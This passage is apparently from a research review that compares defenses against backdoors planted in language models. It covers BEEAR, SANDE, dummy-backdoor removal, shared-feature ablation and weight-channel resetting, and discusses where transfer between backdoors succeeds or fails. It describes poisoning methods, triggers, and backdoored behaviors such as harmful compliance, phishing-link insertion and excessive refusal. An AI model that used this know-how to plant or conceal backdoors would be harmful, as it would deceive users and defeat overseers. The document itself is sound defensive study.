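They also switched the source of the good answers used in the repair from the dataset used to plant the backdoor to a different one, and the ASR stayed at or below 0.19%. This is weak evidence for SANDE on the two Llama 2 models, because ordinary fine-tuning on the new dataset, with no simulated trigger, already cut the ASR to 5.66% and 1.15%. The Qwen 1.5 results are more informative, because SANDE removed backdoors that still worked on about 99% of triggered prompts after ordinary fine-tuning.

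### The same description against other triggers

All the results so far come from the researchers who proposed each method. Re-tests by other groups are less consistent.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted three jailbreak backdoors that differed only in their triggers. The triggers were a random string of letters inserted somewhere in the request, Shakespearean style, and a grammatical pattern (a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why"). Each cell in the table gives the ASR with the trigger, followed by the MT-Bench score.

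| Defense | Random string | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84%; 5.30 | 92.93%; 5.21 | 77.78%; 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58%; 5.40 | 87.88%; 5.44 | 24.24%; 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76%; 5.16 | 90.91%; 5.31 | 76.77%; 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08%; 1.59 | 58.59%; 4.74 | 16.16%; 4.56 |

CROW, which trains a model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next, had almost no effect here. Iwahana and colleagues also tried two treatments that take little compute and use no description of the behavior. One zeroed half of the weights added in fine-tuning, and the other stored the model's weights at lower precision. Neither brought the ASR below 68%.

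BEEAR used the same description of the harm in all three cases, with "Sure" as the unwanted response, and all three backdoors fell within it. Yet the style trigger worked on more than half of the prompts after the repair. An adequate description is therefore not enough to remove a backdoor, because the search must also find a perturbation that resembles the trigger's effect. BEEAR relies on triggers shifting the activations in a uniform direction, but Zeng and colleagues checked this only on fixed strings, and a style may act differently. BEEAR did better against the grammatical pattern, which isn't a fixed string either, but fine-tuning on refusals alone had already cut that backdoor's ASR to 24%.

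On the random string, BEEAR stopped most of the harmful answers, but it also made the model's answers to ordinary questions nearly worthless, with an MT-Bench score of 1.59 out of 10. Iwahana and colleagues measured the ASR with a keyword check that counts an answer as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase, so an ASR of 8% means that most answers to harmful requests contained one. The model may have learned to refuse almost everything, which BEEAR's training on ordinary prompts is supposed to prevent. A defender would at least notice the damage, since BEEAR's stopping rule already requires them to track the MT-Bench score.

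These figures come from one run of each method on 99 test prompts, so a second run could give quite different results. Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defenses, and they ran BEEAR from its official code without reporting that they tuned it. They were also proposing a rival method. BEEAR might have produced a usable model with careful tuning. However, a defender without the trigger would also have to rely on something close to default settings.

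*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), which tested the same Llama model, reports much better results for BEEAR and CROW than Iwahana and colleagues did. BEEAR cut the ASR of an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor from 95.2% to 0.5%, and CROW cut it to 7.2%. But a simpler defense, which the paper calls re-alignment, cut it to 0.0%, so BEEAR's success there doesn't show that simulating a trigger was necessary. BEEAR and CROW most likely did better in this study because the backdoor was easier to remove or the defensive training was stronger. The two research teams also had different interests. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* presents a new attack designed to survive defenses, which looks more impressive if an ordinary backdoor is easy to remove.

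*BackFlush* (2026), which also proposes its own method, reports that models were only about 80% accurate on ordinary inputs after BEEAR, compared with about 99% after SANDE. This result and the score of 1.59 suggest that the rising MT-Bench scores in the original BEEAR tests may not be a reliable guide to the method's side effects on other models. None of these three re-tests includes targeted LAT.

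### Vague responses and vague prompts

Researchers have mostly tested how vague the defender's description of the response can be. In the original tests of all three methods, the defender had a good idea of which prompts the backdoor would act on. The insults in SANDE's tests could appear after any question, so the defender could use any ordinary prompt. For the jailbreak backdoors, the defender had hundreds or thousands of harmful requests.

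The test prompts often came from the same source as the defender's prompts. BEEAR's jailbreak tests used the 120 AdvBench requests left over from the repair. A model that had learned to refuse only requests that resemble AdvBench's, in wording or in subject, would still do well on these tests. The problem may be worse in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, which measured the ASR on 208 AdvBench requests. AdvBench has 520 requests, so if BEEAR used its usual 400 for the repair, at least 88 of the test requests had already appeared in it.

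Two of the experiments avoid this. The 17 programming tasks for BEEAR's code backdoor came from an earlier study of security holes in AI-written code, although the defender's samples came from the attacker. When Li and colleagues repaired models with a different dataset, they still tested them on prompts from the original one.

It would not be hard to test a defender who knows the prompts only vaguely. Researchers could run BEEAR with requests about hacking only, then measure the ASR on requests about poisons. They could also use a backdoor that acts on a narrow subject. Rando and Tramèr made poisoned data of this kind by adding the trigger only to conversations about one harmful topic, such as murder. A general list of harmful requests would in principle cover such a backdoor, but perhaps with only a few relevant examples.

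## What happens when the backdoored behavior falls outside the description?

In all the tests described so far, the defender's description covered the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse when the description misses the backdoor. Their example is an attacker who makes a model produce specific web links while the defender guards against jailbreaks. They report no experiment that tests this expectation.

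An attacker could realistically choose to insert links. A link to a fake login page can do damage even when the user's question is innocent and the rest of the answer is correct and polite. A list of harmful requests paired with "Sure" contains no information about such an answer.

### A model with two behaviors

An invented example shows why a mismatch could leave a backdoor in place. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that are both zero on ordinary prompts. The model complies with harmful requests when a·h₁ > 1, and it inserts the attacker's link when b·h₂ > 1. The weights a and b both start at 1. The trigger adds 2 to h₂ and leaves h₁ unchanged, so b·h₂ equals 2 and the model inserts the link.

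The defender knows only about harmful compliance. A search for a shift that makes the model comply finds (2, 0), which raises a·h₁ to 2. Training then lowers a to 0.4, which brings a·h₁ down to 0.8, and the model refuses again. h₂ is zero throughout this training, so b·h₂ is zero for any b, and changing b would not reduce the loss. The next time the trigger appears, b·h₂ is still 2 and the model still inserts the link. The repair looks successful to the defender because the shift no longer produces compliance.

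The outcome changes if a single weight w controls both behaviors, so that the model complies when w·h₁ > 1 and inserts the link when w·h₂ > 1. Lowering w to 0.4 then stops both the compliance and the link insertion, even though the defender didn't know about the link.

Real networks probably fall in between. Suppose each behavior has its own weight, a or b, and both also depend on a shared weight c. The model complies when c·a·h₁ > 1 and inserts the link when c·b·h₂ > 1. If all three weights start at 1, gradient-based training lowers c and a together because they affect the loss equally. Both end at about 0.63, which is low enough to stop the compliance. The model still inserts the link, because c·b·h₂ is now 0.63 × 1 × 2, or about 1.26, which is above the threshold of 1.

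| Weights | After training | Compliance under the defender's shift (2, 0) | Link insertion under the trigger (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | a = 0.4, b = 1 | 0.8, stops | 2, continues |
| One shared | w = 0.4 | 0.8, stops | 0.8, stops |
| Shared and separate | c = a = 0.63, b = 1 | 0.8, stops | 1.26, continues |

Some shared machinery is therefore not enough, because training has to change the shared part substantially. It may not do so if a smaller change elsewhere also lowers the loss. The performance anchor set could make a large change harder, because it penalizes changes to any weight that ordinary answers also depend on.

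Which behaviors the training corrects depends on which ones the perturbation provokes. If the search had found the shift (2, 2), the model would also have inserted the link during training. The good responses contain no link, so training would have lowered b too, even though the defender didn't intend it. But moving along h₂ doesn't help a search for compliance. The second term in BEEAR's search, which makes the safe response less likely, could in principle lead it toward other behaviors. On a request for help with hacking, though, the easiest way to make a refusal unlikely is probably to make the model comply.

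### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Iwahana and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on mismatch, testing their own method rather than BEEAR. In that method, the defender plants a second backdoor, called a dummy, with a known trigger, then trains the dummy away in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear with it.

For a jailbreak backdoor, the defender adds the word "BadMagic" to 200 harmful requests, pairs them with harmful answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. The training data also include harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model keeps its ordinary safeguards. In the removal stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", paired with refusals. A defender who knew the real backdoor's trigger could apply the same overwrite training to that backdoor. The two stages take less than nine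 minutes in total on one GPU.

Iwahana and colleagues based the method on measurements of how triggers change a model's activations. For each trigger, they averaged the change it made to the activations of a prompt's last token. They then compared the directions of these average changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two jailbreak triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a word and a style, often scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

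All these triggers led to similar answers, which alone might explain the similar activations. To check this, the researchers used a search algorithm to find strings that jailbreak the model without either backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced answers with nearly the same meaning, the two backdoors' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled the searched string's. This supports the concern that BEEAR's search can find a different route to harmful compliance than the one the backdoor uses. However, BEEAR searches through activations instead of text, and 16 prompts are a small sample.

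The method worked well when the dummy and the unknown backdoor had the same target behavior. Across three models that already contained a jailbreak backdoor and three types of trigger, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 55–93% to at most 7.07%. With a dummy that produced the insult "You are stupid", it also removed backdoors that made a Mistral model begin its answers with those words. The ASR fell from at least 96% to at most 3%, although the model's MT-Bench score fell by more than half a point. When the trigger made models give wrong answers to math problems, the method raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, close to its accuracy without the trigger.

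Iwahana and colleagues then tried to remove an unknown backdoor that produced harmful compliance by training away a dummy that produced the insult. The table shows the unknown backdoor's ASR before and after they trained the dummy away, both for this case and for the case where the two behaviors matched. In both cases, the unknown trigger was the same random string, and the researchers planted the dummy and the unknown backdoor in the same round of training.

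| Model | Dummy also produces harmful compliance | Dummy produces an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.77% → 1.01% | 79.80% → 61.62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.82% → 2.02% | 82.83% → 48.48% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.81% → 1.01% | 82.83% → 83.84% |

The removal training reduced the insult dummy's ASR to 2% or less in all three models, but most of the effect didn't carry over to the jailbreak. The insult dummy isn't inherently weak, because insult dummies removed insult backdoors.

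The researchers write that the method "barely reduces" the unknown backdoor's ASR. That fits Mistral, but Qwen's ASR fell by 34 percentage points. Qwen's MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.26 to 4.26, so the training may have disturbed the model more generally. Llama's drop in ASR may not be due to the dummy either. Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy had reduced the same trigger's ASR to 58% on a Llama model, although that model contained only the one backdoor.

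These figures again come from a single small run, and they cover one pair of behaviors in one direction. Iwahana and colleagues did not test whether removing a jailbreak dummy would stop an insult. The experiment also doesn't show directly how BEEAR would behave, because BEEAR trains against a vector it finds in the existing model instead of planting anything. But both methods train a model against one internal change and rely on the unknown trigger causing a similar one. If that assumption fails for one method, there is reason to doubt it for the other.

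### A planted backdoor with a different output

An earlier method of the same kind had much better results with mismatched outputs. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Backdoor Collapse* on models that classify the sentiment of movie reviews. In their main example, the attacker's trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The defender planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model answer "What can I say", and at the same time trained it to have similar activations in its last layer for both. Finally, the defender trained the model to classify reviews correctly when they contained the planted triggers.

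Averaged across three types of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoors fell from 95.6% to 5.9% on a Mistral model, from 95.0% to 2.9% on a Llama model and from 99.3% to 4.4% on a Qwen model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the averages were 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result to what they call answer overwriting. The new training is strong enough that the attacker's trigger also starts to produce "What can I say". Once the old trigger produces the new behavior, removing that behavior disables the old trigger too. In the two-behavior example, the trigger's shift would now lead to something the defender knows how to remove, rather than to the link.

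This could not have happened in the same way in the mismatched experiment by Iwahana and colleagues. They planted the dummy and the jailbreak in the same round of training, which rewarded the model for keeping the two behaviors separate. Planting an insult dummy in a model that already has a jailbreak backdoor might work better, but they report the mismatched case only for joint training.

The two experiments also differ in their prompts. Lin and colleagues planted and removed their triggers on the same kind of movie reviews as the attacker, and the defender had clean examples of that task. In the other experiment, the insult appeared in answers to harmless questions and the jailbreak in answers to harmful ones, so the training to remove the insult would have contained no harmful requests. The failure could be due to the different output, the different prompts, or both.

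### Different outputs, different prompts and unrecognized harm

A backdoor can fall outside a description in several ways, which call for different remedies.

A defender may choose the right prompts but expect the wrong harmful output. Suppose a defender collects programming tasks and examples of code with security holes, but the backdoor makes the model add an advertisement to its code. The defender will search for a perturbation that provokes security holes and may never find one that provokes the advertisement. But the defender still has the correct responses for these tasks, so if the perturbation happens to produce the advertisement, the training will correct it. The movie-review results suggest that the defense can work despite this kind of mismatch. They are weak evidence for harder cases, because "Aha" and "What can I say" are both short fixed phrases at the start of an answer.

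A defender may describe the harmful output correctly but look for it on the wrong prompts. For example, the trigger might make a model insult people who ask about boiling eggs, while the defender searches only on requests about hacking. The defender then needs a wider range of prompts, not more examples of the insult. Widening the range takes fairly little effort, since ordinary questions are easy to collect and good answers to them usually exist.

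The hardest case is harm that the defender would not recognize. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found an example by accident. Using only 1% poisoned data, they tried to reproduce an attack that makes a model write negatively about Joe Biden. About 70% of the resulting models' answers on the topic were positive and none were negative, compared with at most 0.5% positive on comparable topics. They suspect that the model that wrote the poisoned examples, or the one that judged the answers, interpreted sentiment differently from the models in the original study.

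A defender who had described this backdoor as hostility toward a politician would have identified the right topic but expected hostility instead of praise. Someone checking the answers for signs of harm might also have missed them, because praise looks less suspicious than abuse. In this attack, the topic is also the trigger. BEEAR takes its safe responses from the model's own answers to prompts that are supposed to contain no trigger. If a defender did the same with a varied set of ordinary questions, some could be about Biden, and the training would then treat the slanted answers as correct.

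Harm can also be hard to recognize because checking takes effort. A wrong answer to a math problem looks much like a right one. In the math experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, the defender knew that the attacker wanted wrong answers and could plant a dummy backdoor that produced them. A defender without this knowledge would have to consider wrong answers along with insults, links, refusals, advertisements and many other possible targets. Iwahana and colleagues call the set of possible targets essentially unbounded. They suggest planting several dummies with different behaviors and removing them together, but note that this would take more resources and might make the model less useful. Whether removing a few dummies would also remove many other behaviors depends on how much the behaviors have in common, which Bouger and colleagues studied with eight backdoors of four kinds.

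### Tests of BEEAR on other behaviors

No published experiment appears to give BEEAR or targeted LAT a description of one harm and then test a triggered backdoor with a clearly different behavior. Besides jailbreaks, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) includes attacks that slant a model's sentiment or make it refuse, which could be used for such an experiment. One of its triggers made a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refuse 93.33% of the time. A researcher could run BEEAR on that model with the usual harmful requests and "Sure", and measure how often it refuses before and after.

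BEEAR has had some success against backdoors in classification tasks. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), it reduced the ASR of a sentiment backdoor to 28.56%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 100%. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested BEEAR on models that sort news by topic and reviews by sentiment, and on models with a safety-related backdoor. They planted each backdoor in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker might, for example, add the trigger to a negative review and change its label to positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every label stays correct. Either way, the model learns to call a triggered review positive.

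On Llama 3.1 8B, BEEAR reduced the average attack success rate to 17.3% for dirty-label backdoors but left it at about 90% for clean-label ones. The paper's figures for the undefended models aren't fully reliable, because its comparison tables give exactly the same values for three different models, while another table gives different values. But the gap between 17% and 90% is too large for these inconsistencies to explain.

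Zeng, Niu and colleagues don't report which unwanted responses they used, so it is unclear how strongly these results count against the expected limitation. If the defender used harmful requests and "Sure", BEEAR removed a behavior far outside the description, which would be strong evidence against the limitation. If the defender instead used the attacker's label as the unwanted response, the description covered the backdoors and the results are less surprising. Classifiers are also an easy case because the defender can list every possible wrong answer. Movie reviews have two labels and the news dataset has four, but a chatbot can misbehave in too many ways to list.

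The comparison is further evidence that BEEAR can fail for reasons other than a mismatch. The attacker's target was the same for both kinds of poisoning, so a given description should have suited both equally well. Zeng, Niu and colleagues looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Among the features that contributed most to dirty-label backdoors, the most common type became strongly active only when a poisoned model received the trigger. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that were also active in ordinary use. A perturbation may poorly imitate a backdoor that is so mixed up with normal processing.

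The closest thing to a test with the wrong description used an attack that makes models refuse too often. Li, Liu and colleagues trained three small models on data in which 10% of the responses were poisoned, and the models then refused about a quarter of ordinary instructions. The researchers applied BEEAR with its usual jailbreak data, which meant the defense was teaching the models to refuse when they already refused too much.

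In this test, the researchers defined the ASR as the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. BEEAR barely changed this rate for the two Llama models but reduced it for the Qwen model by 39 percentage points on one set of requests and by 53 on another. The Qwen model therefore refused more harmful requests after the repair, but this doesn't show whether it had stopped refusing ordinary ones, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that BEEAR's success against excessive refusal depends on the model. The same Qwen model had also improved the most when they used BEEAR against a jailbreak backdoor, with its ASR falling from 52% to 0%. The simplest explanation is that BEEAR taught this model to refuse harmful requests in both cases.

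The attack also had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor in the usual sense. The model refused ordinary instructions all the time, so training on BEEAR's performance anchor set could reduce the refusals directly, without any perturbation. A triggered refusal backdoor would not affect the model's responses to these prompts, so even a clear success against the untriggered attack would not carry over to it.

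Using BEEAR's jailbreak data against a triggered refusal backdoor could make the backdoor stronger. If the search found a perturbation that resembled the trigger's effect, the training would teach the model to refuse when that perturbation was present, which is what the attacker wanted. Refusal backdoors may also be hard to remove in general. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that they resisted the two treatments it tested more than other backdoors did, probably because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety mechanisms.

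A defender who suspected such a backdoor could reverse BEEAR's data, which its formulas allow. The defender would use ordinary questions, with refusals as the unwanted responses and helpful answers as the correct ones. The performance anchor set would then also need harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the repair did not weaken the model's intended safeguards.

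## Do different backdoored behaviors share machinery that one removal can reach?

In the invented example of a model with two behaviors, a repair aimed at one also stopped the other when a single weight controlled both. Bouger and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing in real models by giving each model eight backdoors and removing one at a time.

The eight backdoors come in four pairs, which switch the text into French or German, make its tone positive or negative, put it in uppercase or lowercase, or produce a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"). The six models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gaperon families and have 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers removed each backdoor by overwrite fine-tuning on web texts that contained its trigger. The other seven triggers never appeared in this training, so any change in those backdoors is a side effect.

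On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also stopped the French one. Most such effects were mutual. Removing a sentiment or fixed-sentence backdoor affected the French one much less, and removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged.

In all the models, the fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the other three kinds. Their ASRs stayed near 100% when backdoors of the other kinds were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing one disturbs parts that other backdoors use, while removing the others disturbs too little of that mechanism.

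Another possible reason is that every model can already control language and letter case. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models, describes the triggers as redirecting an ability the model already has. It distinguishes features that recognize a trigger, features that carry the resulting state forward, and features that reflect the selected behavior. Two backdoors could share any one of these groups of features without sharing the others. A model has no existing ability to announce that its name is Bob, so training may have had to build more of that backdoor from scratch.

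The Gaperon models also show that two backdoors can share machinery even when they were added at different times. The language-switching backdoors were added during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing a language backdoor weakened the lowercase backdoor, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

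### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare what different removals do inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. For every head and block ℓ, the researchers measure how far its activation on the last token of a triggered prompt has moved since before the removal. Averaging over many prompts gives a number dᵢ(ℓ) for removal i. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j is

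CASD(i, j) = Σ over ℓ of | dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ) |.

For the French backdoor, the prompts contain the French trigger, and j is the completed removal of the French backdoor itself. The CASD then measures how closely another removal matches this direct removal.

Suppose a model had only three components, and the direct removal shifted them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same prompts, the CASD is 0.2. If removing "Bob" shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.8. Before any training, all the shifts are zero, so the CASD is 1.0.

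A low CASD went with a low remaining ASR. Their Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, averaged between 0.875 and 0.945 over the backdoors for the four Llama and Qwen models, and around 0.7 for the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold. During a removal, the ASR of the French backdoor stayed near 100% while the CASD fell, then dropped sharply once the CASD was low enough.

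This correlation is weaker evidence for shared machinery than its size suggests. When the French trigger stops working, the model processes a triggered prompt much like an ordinary English one, whichever weights the training changed. Its activations will then probably resemble those after the direct removal, so a low CASD may partly be another sign that the backdoor has stopped working. CASD also ignores the direction in which each component moved, so two removals could shift the same heads by equal amounts in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero.

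A defender can't compute the CASD for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires prompts with its trigger and a finished removal to compare with. The CASD can explain transfer between backdoors that researchers planted themselves, but a defender can't use it to check whether a repair has reached an unknown one.

### The role of the trigger

Each of the eight triggers in the main experiment consists of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues point out that the removal may have taught the models to ignore this pattern, which would suppress several backdoors at once regardless of what their behaviors had in common.

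They tested this by replacing the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone one, but removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of pair, since these two already had little influence on each other. Giving the uppercase backdoor an owl trigger would have been a better test.

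The fixed sentences are some evidence against this explanation. Their triggers have the same form as the others, so a model that had learned to ignore three odd words should have stopped producing these sentences too. Similar triggers therefore can't be enough for transfer, although they may contribute to it.

In their dummy-backdoor experiments, Iwahana and colleagues trained a Llama model with only a jailbreak backdoor, triggered by a random string. Before they planted any dummy backdoor, this model complied with 33% of harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", which it had never seen in training, compared with 5% of the same requests without it. Llama models with a style or grammatical trigger complied with at most 9% of requests containing the word. The first model had apparently learned to respond to strange inserted text in general. The effect isn't universal, because "BadMagic"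 never set off a random-string backdoor that made a Mistral model insult the user.

Removal transferred between backdoors with different triggers when the target behavior was the same. Iwahana and colleagues repeated their jailbreak experiments with dummy backdoors triggered by Bible-style wording or by a grammatical pattern. Removing these dummies cut the attack success rate of every unknown jailbreak backdoor to about 6% or less, including those triggered by a random string.

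### Features that several backdoors use

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for shared machinery in models' activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features, each a direction in activation space. Only a few features are active for any prompt, and many of them correspond to something recognizable, such as text in a particular language.

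To find the features a backdoor uses, the researchers ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same 100 or so triggered prompts. They calculated how much more or less active each feature was in the backdoored model and kept the ten with the largest differences. They did this for three source behaviors: complying with harmful requests, writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and refusing to work without a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three behaviors.

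They then tested the five features on four backdoors they had not used to select them. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, and one made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. The other two made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. The attacker had planted one by fine-tuning (Sentiment-LoRA) and the other by calculating a direct change to selected weights (Sentiment-BadEdit). To suppress a feature, the researchers subtracted a multiple of its direction from the activations while the model processed a triggered prompt. The table shows how far the ASR fell.

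| Feature | Refusal | Country | Sentiment-LoRA | Sentiment-BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 0% | 14% | 0% | 22% |
| F25828 | 100% | 81% | 0% | 5% |
| F33881 | 44% | 79% | 96% | 42% |
| F40485 | 68% | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| F59906 | 30% | 65% | 0% | 3% |

For three of the four backdoors, at least one feature made a large difference. But only 6 of the 20 combinations reached 50%, and the best feature for refusals had no effect on Sentiment-LoRA. A defender would have to know which feature to suppress, which the researchers could tell only by measuring the ASR with the trigger.

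The two sentiment backdoors had the same kind of target behavior, but F33881 reduced one by 96% and the other by 42%. How an attacker plants a backdoor may matter as much as what the backdoor does. Some of the new behaviors were also similar to the old ones. Dangerous advice resembles compliance with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary requests resembles refusing to work without a password. Sentiment errors are a harder test, and only one feature had a large effect on either sentiment backdoor.

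Mahmoud and colleagues also added the features to the activations on prompts without a trigger. Adding F3459 produced the Sentiment-LoRA error on 89% of them and dangerous advice on 78%. They conclude that the features act as a switch between modes of behavior. A large enough disturbance might have similar effects by damaging the model, though, since a damaged classifier also gives wrong labels and gibberish doesn't count as a harmful answer. Repeating the tests with randomly chosen features would help rule this out.

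None of the five shared features reliably reduced the bias from what the researchers call an inductive backdoor. The researchers trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model generalized from these examples, and when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency, it favored Mossad. Only two features controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

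### Blocking the features while a backdoor forms

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features in training. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the defender fine-tunes a model on data that may contain poison and, throughout fine-tuning, removes the directions of the shared features from the model's activations. The model then can't easily learn a backdoor that depends on those features.

On Qwen3-8B, the dangerous-advice backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data and 2% with CAFT. The sentiment backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 8.6%, and the jailbreak's from 95% to 3%. The jailbreak was one of the behaviors used to find the features, so its drop is weaker evidence of transfer. On the smallest Gemma model, the dangerous-advice backdoor's ASR fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%. Average MMLU scores were similar with and without CAFT.

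CAFT acts while the backdoor is forming, so the defender must control the training. These results therefore don't show how to remove an unknown backdoor from a finished model. Finding the features also required a clean model, backdoored versions of it, and prompts with known triggers. Someone who downloads a suspect model usually couldn't meet these conditions, but a company that fine-tunes a trusted model on data from strangers could, because it could plant the source backdoors in copies of its own model.

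### Weights that several planted backdoors change

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, repair finished models without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy. They make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor, with a different trigger and response for each pair. Both copies start with the attacker's backdoor, so subtracting one copy's weights from the other's largely cancels that backdoor's effect and leaves mostly the change that planting a backdoor makes.

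They compare these changes channel by channel in the MLP blocks, where a channel is a small group of weights that works as a unit. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change to channel j in pair i. The channel's score is

sⱼ = average over i of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average over pairs i < k of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)).

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.01, is large if different backdoors change the channel in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels and fine-tunes the model briefly on 200 clean examples.

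Averaged over five kinds of attack, this cut the ASR of refusal backdoors from 82% to 6.7% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 85% to 26% on the 13-billion-parameter version. In Li and Kim's illustration, every planted backdoor produces an insult, such as "You are garbage!". If they also planted only insult backdoors when removing the refusal backdoors, the result is strong evidence that the two behaviors share machinery, but it is weaker evidence if some of the planted backdoors produced refusals.

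When the defender could change only an add-on set of weights, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one refusal backdoor to 10.7%. Resetting randomly chosen channels and fine-tuning left it at 90.7%, so the planted backdoors did help locate channels that the unknown one used. But ranking channels by the size of the change alone worked just as well (10.3%), while ranking them by agreement in direction left the ASR at 77%. Different backdoors may therefore change the same channels in different ways. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method that builds a "prototype" from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match it.

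Li and Kim also found that backdoors are highly redundant. Undoing the attacker's changes to the MLP blocks in fewer than 12 consecutive layers of a Llama 2 model left the backdoor working, wherever those layers were. A removal aimed at another behavior could therefore disable some of the shared parts without stopping the backdoor.

### Gathering unknown backdoors around known ones

Lin and colleagues' method relies on answer overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger also starts to produce the planted answer. It doesn't depend on finding machinery that two backdoors already share.

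The researchers have direct evidence that planting new triggers moves the old backdoor to different layers. They disabled attention heads one at a time, by making each head attend equally to all earlier tokens, and measured how much the old trigger's success rate dropped. In one model, the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" at first depended most on layers 5 and 11, where disabling a head cut the success rate by 97% on average. After the planting, disabling a head in those layers cut it by about 20%, while the effect in layer 7 rose from 19% to 96%. In another model, the most important layer for the old trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the most important layer for the planted triggers.

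Lin and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that the old and new triggers produce similar activations in the last layer. This is less informative because the last layer determines the next word, so triggers that lead to the same answer would produce similar activations there even if all the earlier processing differed. The activations for different triggers did differ in the middle layers.

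The "CalatheaOrnata" model is a harder test of the method than the movie-review tasks used in most of the experiments. Its backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests in full, which has little in common with the planted answer, "What can I say". The method left an attack success rate of at most 8.25% on this model, another jailbreak model and one whose attacker had edited its weights directly. It worked less well against a grammatical trigger, where 23% of the attacks on a Llama 3 model still succeeded. Attacks using inserted words and phrases succeeded at most 7.5% of the time on the same model, but those tests used movie reviews instead of harmful requests, so the type of trigger may not fully explain the difference.

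### Why transfer succeeds in some experiments and fails in others

In the mismatched experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, removing an insult backdoor left most of a jailbreak backdoor in place. The table compares this result with others in which the defender removed one backdoor and measured a different one.

| Study | Removed backdoor → other backdoor | Planted together? | Similar triggers? | Similar prompts? | Did the other one stop? |
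|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues | German → French | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bouger and colleagues | Lowercase → French, in Gaperon | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bouger and colleagues | French → fixed sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Jailbreak → jailbreak | Both ways tested | Both ways tested | Yes | Yes |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Insult → jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not |
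| Lin and colleagues | Fixed phrase → jailbreak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing one of two backdoors planted together has removed the other in some cases but not in others. Similar triggers don't reliably predict the result either. Inserted strings triggered both the insult and the jailbreak, and also the fixed sentences that survived the removal of French.

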